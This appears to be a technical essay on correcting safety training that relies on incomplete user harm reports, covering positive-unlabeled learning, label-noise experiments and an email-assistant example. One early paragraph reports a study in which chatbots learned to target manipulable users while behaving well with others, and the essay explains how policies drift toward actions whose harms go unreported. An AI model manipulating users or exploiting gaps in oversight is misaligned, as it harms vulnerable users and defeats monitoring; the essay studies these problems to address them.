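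### What happens after retraining

Suppose the company deploys the policy that always uses B and collects another 100,000 uses. B does harm 4,000 times, and users report 200 of those harms. The recorded harm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.2%, so the new policy looks much safer to anyone judging it by complaints, but the true rate rises from 3% to 4%.

The overall reporting rate has also fallen, from 20% to 5%, because the policy has moved to the method whose harms users seldom report. A company that had carefully measured the old rate and still multiplied reported harms by five would estimate the new harm rate at 1%. The new log also contains no uses of A. If the company retrains on that log alone, the learner's pessimism will penalize A as an unfamiliar action and favor the worse method.

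The program can drift this way without intent because training favours actions with high reward and low recorded cost. An action's recorded cost can be low because the action is safe or because nobody reports its harms. The more actions the program can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one high-reward action has a low recorded cost only because its harms went unreported.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses a related loop, in which a model sends an officer to one of two districts each day and then learns from the crimes the officer finds there. In both systems, the last predictions influence which data is collected next, but the police model sends officers back to places with many recorded crimes, while a safety constraint pushes a program away from recorded harm and towards actions with few records.

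The clearest experimental evidence that models can learn to find gaps in feedback comes from language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment goes further than under-reporting because the vulnerable users rewarded the bad behaviour, whereas a user who reports nothing only fails to penalise it. The models also learned by interacting with the simulated users, which gave them more chances to discover which users were vulnerable than a fixed log would.

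### Experiments that corrupt safety labels

Most tests of robustness to bad safety labels introduce errors in both directions. Low and colleagues trained their system on 1,000 labelled runs per task and gave each label a fixed chance of being wrong, so that some violations passed as acceptable and some acceptable behaviour counted as a violation. The limit on cost was 25. These were the average costs of the trained policies:

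| Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

Hopper exceeded the limit at every noise level. At 20% noise, three of the four tasks exceeded it, two of them only slightly. Results varied widely between training runs, and the 49.0 figure has a standard deviation of 55. At the highest noise level, reward fell on all four tasks, by more than a third on AntRun. Low and colleagues conclude that their method withstands moderate noise and tends to become more conservative as noise increases.

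Part of that conservatism probably comes from the direction of the errors. The method aims for a policy whose runs are acceptable at least 90% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a perfectly safe policy would be labelled "acceptable" only 80% of the time, so it would miss the target and the method would always be pushed towards more caution. If the log instead kept only one violation mark in four, a policy that violated the limit in 40% of its runs would be marked in only 10% of them and would meet the target. (This reasoning assumes an accurate estimator. Low and colleagues instead attribute the caution to noisy labels making the predictions more variable, which loosens the bound that the method uses and so makes its constraint more conservative.) Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about under-reporting, and if anything it makes the method look safer than it would be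 on such a log.

The random label flips in Gelo and colleagues' test have the same limitation. The researchers also shifted the stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction, as an inattentive supervisor might. But the learner can still infer from a late signal that the run went wrong, which it can't do when the signal is missing.

Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the comparisons that train their safety score. The score became only mildly less precise, and the method never certified a training set it should have refused. The protection came from a separate sample of 200 correctly labeled runs. If those labels had come from user reports, the certificate would mean little. If users reported only one in four unsafe runs, a training set with 80% unsafe runs would appear to be 20% unsafe and could pass their 25% limit.

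A few experiments do have errors that hide harm. One is the DSRL benchmark's own test, but it changed rewards as well as costs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) come closer in *OSIL*, whose method learns from a few runs marked as harmful and a large unmarked pool. On a task in which a robot circles inside a boundary, they cut the number of marked runs from 50 to as few as 5. The marked runs are also in the pool, so a run that loses its mark stays in the data unmarked, as an unreported harm would. Safety got steadily worse as marks were removed, both for their method and for the alternatives. They attribute this to poorer coverage, since with fewer marked runs, some kinds of bad behaviour have no marked examples.

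However, OSIL assumes only that marked runs are worse on average than unmarked ones, which remains true when most harms are unmarked. A learner that treats every unmarked run as safe would presumably do worse. Burnwal and colleagues chose the marked runs at random from among the most harmful, so the experiment resembles a constant reporting rate within that group. They also tested the opposite error by replacing 20% of the marked runs with ordinary ones from the pool, and OSIL still beat the alternatives.

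This kind of method is likely to be used soon on data with real under-reporting. *SafeMIL* (2025), which also learns from a few bad runs and many unlabelled ones, suggests using toxic content reported by chatbot users as bad examples. Those examples would cover only the kinds of toxicity that users notice and report.

There appears to be no published experiment that deletes harm marks at different rates for different actions, leaves the rest of the log alone and trains a policy on the result. Such an experiment would be easy to run because the simulators behind DSRL record every cost. A researcher could delete 95% of the costs from one kind of hazard and half of those from another, train the standard methods, and check the policies against the full record. Without such a test, the reversal between A and B has been shown only by arithmetic, and nobody knows how often it would happen in practice.

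Researchers who simulate crime prediction have gone further. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies the same reporting probability to crime records from every Baltimore neighbourhood, and acknowledges that different probabilities would affect the results. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) varies the probability by district, using survey data on how often victims in Bogotá report crimes. The predicted hotspots moved from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting to districts where victims report more. A police force that followed these predictions would neglect some of the places with the most crime, for the same reason that the email assistant prefers B.

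## Correcting the labels when every harm is equally likely to be reported

The email assistant chose the more harmful way to delete messages because users reported the other method's mistakes ten times as often. If users reported every harm with the same probability, that probability alone would be enough to correct the log. Most PU learning methods rely on this assumption, called constant reporting.

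Reports of drug reactions violate the assumption that every harm is equally likely to be reported. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, describe the same problem with diagnoses in medical records. But some logs do satisfy the assumption. Bekker and Davis describe doctors who test both ill and healthy patients and file only the positive results. If the doctors choose whom to test at random, every ill patient has the same chance of being recorded. A company's logs would also satisfy the assumption if it checked a random 6% of its assistant's sessions and stored only the harms.

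### Dividing by the reporting probability

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved the central result in a few lines. The recorded harm rate is the true rate times the reporting probability, and constant reporting makes that probability the same number e for every x. Dividing by it gives

P(y=1|x) = P(z=1|x) / e

An ordinary classifier trained to predict the marks estimates the numerator. Suppose it gives an interaction a score of 0.03 and e is 0.06, as it is for drug reactions. The chance of harm is then 0.03/0.06, or 50%.

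Dividing by e leaves the ranking unchanged, so an operator who wants to review the thousand riskiest sessions doesn't need to know e. A yes-or-no decision does depend on e, because the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.5e, which is 0.03 here. No accurate score can exceed e, which also gives a rough check on its value. If users marked 10% of some large group of sessions, e cannot be 6%.

Elkan and Noto also work out what the absence of a mark tells us. With g for the score, the chance that an unmarked interaction did harm is

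P(y=1|x, z=0) = (1 − e)/e · g/(1 − g)

For g = 0.03 and e = 0.06 this is 48%, so the missing report lowers the chance of harm by only two points, from 50%. If users reported 90% of harms, a missing report would lower it to 9%. Elkan and Noto use these probabilities to train a second classifier. Each unmarked interaction enters the training data twice, once as a harmful example and once as a harmless one, with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 in this case.

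The division works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, as Bekker and Davis note. Dividing by e = 0.06 multiplies any error by almost 17, so an error of 0.01 in the score becomes an error of about 17 percentage points in the estimated chance of harm. An engineer who gave the rare marked examples extra weight in training has to correct the scores for that weighting before dividing.

### Estimating the reporting probability from recorded harms

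Where harm is certain, P(y=1|x) is 1 and the score equals e. To estimate e, Elkan and Noto therefore set aside some recorded harms, train the classifier on the rest of the log, and average its scores on the harms they set aside. Scores on the training examples could be too high because the classifier may have memorized them. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial data points, with a fifth of the positives labeled. The average over 20 held-out examples was 0.193, and the true value of e was 0.2.

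The proof assumes that every recorded harm comes from a situation in which harm was certain. Suppose only half the recorded harms do, and the other half come from situations in which harm occurs one time in five. With e = 0.06, the scores are 0.06 and 0.012, and their average is 0.036. Dividing by 0.036 instead of 0.06 turns the 50% chance of harm into 83%.

Elkan and Noto also propose using the highest score in the held-out data. This would give the right answer here because it only requires harm to be certain in some situations, a weaker requirement that Bekker and Davis call "local certainty". However, the estimate depends on a single example and is much noisier.

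Even local certainty may not hold. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, consider it unrealistic in medicine, where symptoms rarely make a diagnosis certain. When the email assistant deletes a message, it does harm only if the user needed that message, and the log may not show whether they did. If the riskiest situation in the log leads to harm 40% of the time, the highest accurate score is 0.4e.

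This error is on the cautious side. An estimate of 0.4e makes every harm rate look 2.5 times its true value, so a learner with a budget of d would keep true harm below 0.4d. The assistant would give up some useful actions but would not exceed the budget, provided the reporting rate is constant.

### Correcting the training loss

A second approach changes what the classifier minimizes. Let ℓ(f(x), 1) be the penalty for giving x the score f(x) when the interaction was harmful, and ℓ(f(x), 0) the penalty when it was harmless. With complete labels, the expected penalty, or risk, would be

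R(f) = q · E_harmful[ℓ(f(x), 1)] + (1 − q) · E_harmless[ℓ(f(x), 0)]

The log has no verified-safe examples from which to estimate the second average. But the whole log is a mixture of harmful and harmless interactions in the proportions q and 1 − q. It is therefore possible to treat everything as harmless and then subtract the part that came from harmful interactions:

R(f) = q · E_harmful[ℓ(f(x), 1)] + { E_log[ℓ(f(x), 0)] − q · E_harmful[ℓ(f(x), 0)] }

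Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, introduced this kind of rewriting for classification errors, and later work extended it to other losses. The two averages come from different data:

- E_harmful is the average over all harmful interactions. The learner estimates it from the recorded harms, which are a random sample of all harms if reporting is constant.
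- E_log is the average over the entire log, marked and unmarked interactions together.

The email log marks only 50 of the 200 harmful sessions. The formula first adds up the loss for all 10,000 sessions as if they were harmless. It then has to remove the loss for the 200 harmful sessions, but nobody knows which 150 unmarked sessions did harm, so it subtracts this loss four times for each of the 50 marked sessions.

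E_log should be averaged over the whole log, including the marked sessions. Many PU methods assume that the unlabeled examples are a separate sample drawn from all the data, but the unmarked part of a single log excludes the recorded harms. In the email log, harms make up 1.5% of the unmarked sessions and 2% of the whole. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that this mismatch had distorted comparisons throughout the field. They correct it by putting the labeled examples back into the unlabeled set when computing the average, which raised the unbiased method's accuracy from 66% to 77% in one image-recognition test. The mismatch matters less when people report few harms, because fewer sessions are missing from the unmarked part.

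### Why the corrected loss can go below zero

The part in braces estimates the penalty on harmless interactions. The true penalty cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because it is a difference between two averages. A flexible neural network can memorize the recorded harms and score them close to 1. The penalty for calling them harmless then becomes very large, and the formula subtracts it.

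Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed this happening on images of handwritten digits. With 100 labeled digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones, the unbiased estimate kept falling on the training data while performance on new digits got worse. Their correction, nnPU, does not let the estimated penalty on harmless cases fall below zero:

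R_nn(f) = q · E_harmful[ℓ(f(x), 1)] + max{ 0, E_log[ℓ(f(x), 0)] − q · E_harmful[ℓ(f(x), 0)] }

We can compare two classifiers on the email log, using q = 2% and the usual cross-entropy loss. The first has memorized the 50 marked sessions and scores them 0.999 and all other sessions 0.001. The second correctly identifies all 200 harmful sessions and scores them 0.9 and all other sessions 0.01.

| | Memorizes the 50 marks | Finds all 200 harms |
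|---|---|---|
| Penalty on harmful sessions | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Estimated penalty on harmless sessions | −0.103 | 0.010 |
| Unbiased estimate of the risk | −0.103 | 0.012 |
| Non-negative estimate | 0.00002 | 0.012 |
| True risk | 0.105 | 0.012 |

The unbiased estimate is much lower for the useless classifier, and would fall further if the classifier's scores for the marked sessions moved closer to 1. The maximum in nnPU removes that incentive. However, the final non-negative estimate is still lower for the memorizing classifier, so the training method also matters a great deal. Kiryo and colleagues train the network on small batches of data, and whenever the estimated penalty on harmless cases in a batch becomes too negative, they adjust the network in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorizing. In the digit experiment, nnPU had the lowest risk on new digits, below both the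 unbiased method and an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positive and 50 negative examples. But about half the digits were positive, which makes the task very different from finding rare harms.

### Estimating how common harm is

The corrected loss uses q, and the division uses e. Either can be calculated from the other and the share of interactions with a mark, which equals e · q. In the email log, 0.5% of sessions have a mark, so if e = 25%, then q = 2%.

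Suppose the assistant permanently deleted something in 500 of the 10,000 logged sessions, and 40 of the 50 recorded harms came from those sessions. Under constant reporting, about 80% of all harms must have come from them too. At most 500 harms can have come from those sessions, so the total can be at most 500/0.8 = 625. Any total from 50 to 625 fits the log equally well.

Standard estimators return the top of this range, here 625 harms or 6.25%. They look for the part of the log where this ratio is smallest:

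estimated q = minimum of (share of the log in that part) / (share of recorded harms in that part)

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the best-bin method, which trains a classifier and defines each part as all the cases that score above a given threshold. The estimate is exact if some threshold excludes every harmless case but keeps some harmful ones.

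In the example, this would require every permanent deletion to have done harm. Only 160 of the 500 did (32%), and the other 40 harms happened elsewhere. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) shows that with unlimited data these estimators return the true prevalence divided by the highest chance of harm in any situation, which here is 2%/0.32 = 6.25%. To return the true prevalence itself, they need a condition called irreducibility, which means that no fraction of the harmless interactions, however small, has the same distribution of features as the harmful ones. Other methods make stronger assumptions, the strongest being that harmful and harmless interactions do not overlap at all.

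Nobody can check irreducibility from the marks. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) explains that the labeled examples and the mixture determine at most the upper limit, and that the condition has to be assumed. The simplest estimators overshoot whenever the classes overlap, and *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a penalty designed to remove that bias. But where even the riskiest situations are often harmless, no method can distinguish 200 harms from 625 without further information.

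Checking a random sample of the permanent deletions can be enough to correct the estimate. If reviewers find that 32% of the sample did harm, multiplying 6.25% by 0.32 gives the correct 2%. Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that an upper limit on the harmful share can also help. If the reviewers can say only that at most half of the deletions did harm, the estimate falls to 3.1%, which is still too high but much closer. In either case, the reviewers don't have to look at the other 9,500 sessions.

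Using a situation in which harm is certain can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose 50 sessions ended with the user asking where a deleted message had gone, and all of them did harm. Those users already know something is wrong, so they may well report harm more often than others. If they mark 40 of these 50 sessions, the highest score is 0.8, and dividing the 50 marks in the whole log by 0.8 gives an estimate of about 63 harms instead of 200. The features that make harm obvious to the program are likely to make it obvious to the user too, and the estimate is then too low, which is more dangerous than one that is too high.

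### What a wrong prevalence does to the threshold

Write q̂ for the estimate of q. Dividing the scores by the matching estimate of e and applying a threshold of 0.5 flags an interaction when its true chance of harm is at least q/(2q̂). The formula that du Plessis and colleagues give for their version of the corrected loss leads to the same threshold. For a true prevalence of 2%:

| Estimated prevalence | True chance of harm needed for a flag |
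|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 4% | 25% |
| 6.25% | 16% |

If the estimated prevalence is less than half the true value, the classifier flags nothing. Du Plessis and colleagues prove that learning fails in this case. A program that treats every unmarked session as safe is an extreme example, because it puts the prevalence at 0.5%. With the estimate of 6.25%, the classifier would flag all permanent deletions, although two thirds of them did no harm.

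Small errors in estimating prevalence matter because harm is rare. Underestimating a 2% prevalence by one percentage point disables the classifier, but the same error at 95% prevalence would move the threshold only from 50% to 50.5%.

### How well the methods work when positives are rare

Bekker and Davis compared nine ways of estimating q under constant reporting. The average error ranged from 0.08 for their own method to 0.37 for one that uses a penalty, with Elkan and Noto's estimator at 0.27. In ten of the eleven data sets at least a third of the examples were positive, so these results are weak evidence about errors in the email log, where the true prevalence is 2%. An error of 0.08 there would be four times the prevalence. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) addresses cases where the prevalence changes. It estimates the prevalence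 in a new, unlabeled population from PU data on an old one, and gives an error bound that users can calculate. This could suit a company whose assistant has moved to new customers.

Estimates from road-accident records have been much more accurate, but the problem was easier. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) studied 4.9 million crashes in four US states, of which 4% to 14% were coded as involving an animal. Within a state, their estimates differed from the coded rate by no more than 0.001. However, they treated the codes as correct, so the result shows that counting rare events from scores can work when the training labels are complete. If police everywhere left out half the animal collisions, the same procedure would reproduce the incomplete count.

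Bello and colleagues also found that the detail in the records mattered more than how rare the crashes were. About 4% of crashes in both Utah and Colorado had an animal code, but the model had 23 fields in Utah and ten in Colorado. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks true cases above the others, was 0.88 in Utah and 0.64 in Colorado. A more detailed log of an assistant's actions might likewise reveal situations in which harm is nearly certain. Models also ranked crashes well in states they had not been trained on, but their probabilities and thresholds did not carry over.

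Choosing among PU methods is hard without verified-safe examples to test them on. Wang and colleagues note that many published experiments used such examples to tune their methods, which a real user could not do. In their benchmark of 17 methods, they instead test measures that need only positive and unlabeled data, and they find no overall winner. One measure is how often recorded positives score above unlabeled cases. In one test, nnPU tuned with this measure ranked images as well as nnPU tuned with the true labels, but its accuracy was 63% instead of 78% because its threshold was wrong. Putting the labeled examples back into the unlabeled set reduced that gap to about one percentage point.

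The most direct evidence on rare positives comes from Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*. They took 14 data sets with between 1% and 14% positives and hid some of the positive labels at random. The scores below are the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | 25% of positives labeled | 75% labeled |
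|---|---|---|
| nnPU with a neural network | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees, unlabeled treated as negative | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| nnPU with boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Random forest designed for rare positives | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees with all labels | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With tree-based models, correcting for missing labels recovered most of the performance lost to hidden labels. Treating unlabeled cases as negative did poorly. When every harm is equally likely to be reported, that approach is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the classifier has learned the probabilities exactly, and these data sets have at most 5,000 rows. The neural networks did barely better than guessing. Zavitsanos and Paliouras did not train one on complete labels, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to nnPU and how much to using a neural network on small tables.

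Many harm logs are harder to learn from than even the hardest of these tests. With 5,000 rows, 1% positives and a quarter of the positives labeled, there are about twelve labeled cases before any are set aside for testing. If only 6% of the positives were labeled, which is the reporting rate for drug reactions, there would be three.

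## Correcting the labels when some harms are reported more than others

Constant reporting leaves only one unknown number, e, to estimate. When reporting varies, each kind of interaction has its own unknown reporting probability:

P(z=1|x) = e(x) · P(y=1|x)

The log shows only the rate of reported harm, which is the true harm rate multiplied by the share of harms that users report. Users marked 0.2% of the uses of method B, the email assistant's faster way of deleting messages, as harmful. In the example, the true harm rate is 4% and users report 5% of the harms. But 0.2% also fits a harm rate of 0.4% with 50% reporting, or a harm rate of 0.2% with full reporting. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the reported rate, but it would not help to choose between these explanations, so the harm rate is not identifiable from the marks. Bekker and Davis point out that a model in which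 people report every harm always fits the data perfectly.

Any correction therefore needs information from outside the marks. Most research on the problem assumes feature-dependent reporting, meaning the chance of a report depends only on features in the log, such as the deletion method.

### When the reporting probabilities are known

Sometimes the people who designed the recording process know e(x). For example, an AI company would know e(x) if it reviewed a random 50% of one kind of session and a random 5% of another, and its reviewers recognised every harm.

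Bekker and colleagues use these probabilities as weights. For every recorded harm there should be about 1/e(x) harms in total, of which all but one are unmarked. The unmarked ones are already in the log, where a learner counts them as harmless, so the correction has to add them as harms and also subtract them from the harmless cases:

- A recorded harm counts 1/e(x) times as harmful and 1 − 1/e(x) times as harmless. The second weight is negative unless e(x) is 1.
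- An unmarked interaction counts once as harmless.

For 50,000 uses of each deletion method, this gives the true totals:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harms | 500 | 100 |
| Reporting probability | 50% | 5% |
| Weight of each as harmful | 2 | 20 |
| Weight of each as harmless | −1 | −19 |
| Corrected harmful uses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Corrected harmless uses | 49,500 − 500 = 49,000 | 49,900 − 1,900 = 48,000 |

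The proof that this works on average is short. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty for the model's score if the interaction was harmful, and ℓ₀ the penalty if it was harmless. A harmless interaction never gets a mark, so it always contributes ℓ₀, as it should. A harmful one gets a mark with probability e, so its average contribution is

e · [(1/e)ℓ₁ + (1 − 1/e)ℓ₀] + (1 − e)ℓ₀ = ℓ₁ + (e − 1)ℓ₀ + (1 − e)ℓ₀ = ℓ₁

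which is also correct. The engineer needs e(x) only for the recorded harms, because the unmarked interactions all have a weight of one.

### Noise and errors in the weights

Low reporting makes the corrected estimate noisy. The margin of error on B's recorded rate was 0.04 percentage points. The weight of 20 multiplies this to 0.8 points, so the estimate for B is 4% ± 0.8 points, compared with 2% ± 0.2 points for A.

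Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, work out the effect on training. Take an interaction that two classifiers label differently, and let h be its chance of harm. The expected squared difference between the classifiers' weighted losses is

1 + 4h(1 − e)/e

With full reporting this is 1. If harm is certain, it is 5 when people report half of all harms and 77 when they report 5%. Coudray and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the classifier's extra error. Apart from a logarithm, this limit depends on the size of the log only through its product with the lowest reporting probability. If that probability is 5%, a log would need to be about twenty times as long as a fully labelled one to give the same guarantee. They also prove a nearly matching lower limit, so no other method could do much better in the worst case.

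Bekker and colleagues' error bound does not contain e. It caps each term at the largest ordinary loss, but a single harm with a weight of 20 can contribute 20 times that much, so the bound looks too optimistic.

Wrong reporting probabilities cause a separate problem, which more data does not fix. If the engineer uses an estimate ê in place of the true probability e, each real harm counts e/ê times on average. Suppose the engineer thinks that users report 10% of B's mistakes when they report 5%. B's estimated harm rate is then 2% instead of 4%, which is within the budget of 2.5%, so the learner picks B again. The same five-point error for A would only lower its estimate from 2% to 1.8%. Bekker and colleagues warn mainly about setting e too low, but for a safety limit, setting it too high is worse because it underestimates harm.

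Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, rescale the weights to add up to one, which cancels any error that multiplies all the reporting probabilities by the same factor. The method then needs the true prevalence from another source, and they assume it is known. With biased labels, their weights raised the accuracy of nnPU from 88% to 92% on handwritten digits, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on Alzheimer's disease data.

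### Estimating harm and reporting together

Usually nobody knows e(x), so researchers fit one model of harm and another of reporting to the same log. Bekker and Davis use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the models:

1. Start with rough estimates of the chance of harm, h, and the reporting probability, e, for every interaction.
2. For each unmarked interaction, compute the chance that it did harm anyway with Elkan and Noto's formula, now using a separate e for each interaction. For one with h = 40% and e = 5%, this is 39%.
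3. Refit the harm model with these chances as weights, as Elkan and Noto do.
4. Refit the reporting model on the known and probable harms. Recorded harms count as reported, and this interaction counts as an unreported harm with weight 0.39.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

The loop can settle on a wrong answer. If the reporting estimates start at 100%, step 2 finds no unreported harms, and step 4 returns 100% again. Bekker and Davis therefore shrink the reporting estimates a little in each round, which pushes the loop towards answers with more unreported harms.

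Bekker and colleagues tested a version of EM on eight data sets with reporting probabilities between 20% and 80%. They specified which features affected reporting, and the method ranked cases better than two methods that assume a constant reporting probability. The mean squared error of its estimates of e was below 0.1 on all but one data set, which they call very accurate. Guessing 50% every time would give an error of at most 0.09, but they add that many of the errors were close to zero.

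Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, instead fit the product directly to the marks. Their loss for one interaction is

−z · log(e·h) − (1 − z) · log(1 − e·h)

where e and h are both logistic functions, S-shaped curves that turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, had proved that if both functions really have this form and the features can take any numerical value, the log determines the two functions but not which is which. For method A, the marks cannot distinguish harm in 2% of uses with half of it reported from harm in half of all uses with 2% of it reported. The theorem also needs features with many values. Two deletion methods give only two recorded rates, while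 two logistic functions have four unknown coefficients.

One could tell the two functions apart mathematically by assuming that the features have larger coefficients, in total, for harm than for reporting. Rejchel and colleagues call this assumption "impossible to verify in practice", and their algorithm instead treats the two functions differently. It finds the unmarked case most similar to each recorded positive, then adds any other unmarked case that looks at least as likely to be positive as one of these. It fits the reporting model to that set together with the recorded positives. This is a sensible way to decide which function is which, but it could easily miss harms that look nothing like the reported ones.

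They tested the algorithm on 20 data sets with known classes, hiding some of the positive labels. The table gives its wins, draws and losses with 30% of the positives still labeled. LBE is another EM method, and the last column is for an earlier method by Furmańczyk and colleagues.

| Reporting probability | Unmarked treated as negative | EM of Bekker and colleagues | LBE | Furmańczyk and colleagues |
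|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19–1–0 | 17–3–0 | 1–18–1 | 3–12–5 |
| Logistic curve | 20–0–0 | 18–2–0 | 3–16–1 | 14–6–0 |
| Cauchy curve | 20–0–0 | 18–2–0 | 1–17–2 | 9–11–0 |
| Close to a sudden step | 19–1–0 | 18–2–0 | 3–17–0 | 15–5–0 |

The algorithm worked well with reporting curves it was not designed for, although LBE did about as well. But in all three uneven schemes, Rejchel and colleagues computed the reporting probability from the coefficients of a model that predicts the true class, so the most probable positives were also the most likely to be labeled. Under method B, the most probable positives are the least likely to be labeled, and these experiments do not show how well the algorithm would work in that case.

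The closest AI application corrects for missing praise rather than missing reports of harm. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learns which chatbot answers users like from actions such as copying. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so a missing copy means different things in the two settings. The method trains one network to predict whether a user likes an answer and another to predict the chance that the user acts on that preference. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of answers rated for how harmful they are, it explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% when every uncopied answer was treated as disliked. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the result scored 0.93 instead of 0.84 on the safety test HarmBench.

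These results are promising, but the feedback was simulated. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that it has correctly estimated how likely each answer is to be liked and acted on. The two networks take the same inputs and are interchangeable in the formulas, so they have the same problem as the two logistic functions. The good results must therefore depend partly on something else, such as where training started or how the feedback was simulated.

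### What can separate harm from reporting

Bekker and Davis assume that reporting depends on fewer features than harm does. Suppose that users' reports depend only on the deletion method, while harm also depends on the type of message. Reporting is then constant within each method, so the engineer can correct the labels for A and B separately with the techniques for constant reporting. Each method still needs some situation in which harm is certain, such as deleting the only copy of a signed contract. But users probably notice a missing contract sooner than a missing newsletter, so the type of message affects reporting too. The user may also affect reporting, as in the example in *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026), where highly active users are more likely to get a label.

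Choosing the right features can determine whether the correction works. In *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, Weng and Engelhard (2026) simulated 4,000 patients with four features, two of which determined who had a disease and two of which determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. When they specified which two features affected diagnosis, their model did nearly as well as one trained on the true labels, but the same model with all four features failed completely.

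An operator can also create a feature that affects reporting but not harm. Suppose the company shows users a list of deleted messages after a random half of B's uses, and 2% of those uses receive a mark, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The list has increased the reporting rate tenfold. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 10% without the list, and B's true harm rate must be at least 2%. The operator cannot tell from the experiment whether reporting rose from 5% to 50% or from 10% to 100%. The experiment also fails if the list prevents harm, for example because users restore messages in time.

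Some methods assume that more obvious cases are more likely to get a label. Bekker and Davis describe a version in which the chance of a label rises with the chance of being positive. Recorded rates then rank actions correctly even though they are too low. This assumption is plausible for abusive language, where users are probably more likely to report a blatant slur than a borderline insult, but it is a bad one for subtle harms. A stricter version makes e a fixed multiple of h, so the recorded rate is proportional to h². Recorded rates of 1% for A and 0.2% for B would then imply that A is about 2.2 times as harmful as B, when A is really half as harmful.

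The timing of reports can help when harms are reported late. Weng and Engelhard fit a curve to the time until diagnosis and use it to estimate how many cases doctors have yet to find. This requires follow-up long enough for the curve to flatten, at which point they treat the remaining patients as healthy. If complaints about deleted messages stop after two months, though, the remaining users may include many who were harmed but will never complain, and timing would not correct for them. Even in their medical setting, Weng and Engelhard recommend timing models only when diagnosis is selective and nobody can identify the features that govern it.

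Separate estimates of the chance of harm would solve the problem more directly. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives each recorded positive an estimate of how likely a case with those features is to be positive. Dividing the recorded rate by this estimate gives e(x). If reviewers judge that deletions like B's do harm 4% of the time and the recorded rate is 0.2%, then e(x) is 5%.

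With a tenth of the positives labelled, the method's ranking score on handwritten digits was 0.90, against 0.88 for a similar method that assumes constant reporting. On two data sets where human annotators supplied the estimates, the method did no better than the best alternative. In the main experiments, the estimates came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, twice as many as the 5,000 in the training data, and anyone with that many labels could learn from them directly.

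Kumagai and colleagues prove that their ranking still holds if the estimates are all too high or all too low, as long as their order is right. A budget depends on the actual harm rates, so these errors would matter there. An AI monitor could supply the estimates cheaply, but one trained on user reports would probably underrate the harms that users miss.

### Harms that nobody reports

All the weighting methods need e(x) to be above zero wherever harm occurs. Suppose the assistant has a third method, C, which moves messages to a hidden folder. C causes harm 1,000 times, and no one reports it. There are no recorded harms to multiply, so the corrected harm rate for C is zero, and a larger log only makes this estimate look more certain.

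A reporting rate close to zero is almost as bad as a rate of zero. If users report one in a thousand of C's 1,000 harms, the log will contain one mark on average, with a weight of 1,000, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. The estimated number of harms is right on average, but in any single log it is likely to be 0, 1,000 or 2,000.

Engineers often cap large weights to keep training stable, which brings back the original error. Kumagai and colleagues rounded every recorded rate below 1% up to 1% and found that their results did not depend much on this choice. In the email log, however, the same rule would cut B's weight from 20 to 4, lowering its estimated harm rate from 4% to 0.8%. A's estimated rate would stay at 2%, so the learner would pick B.

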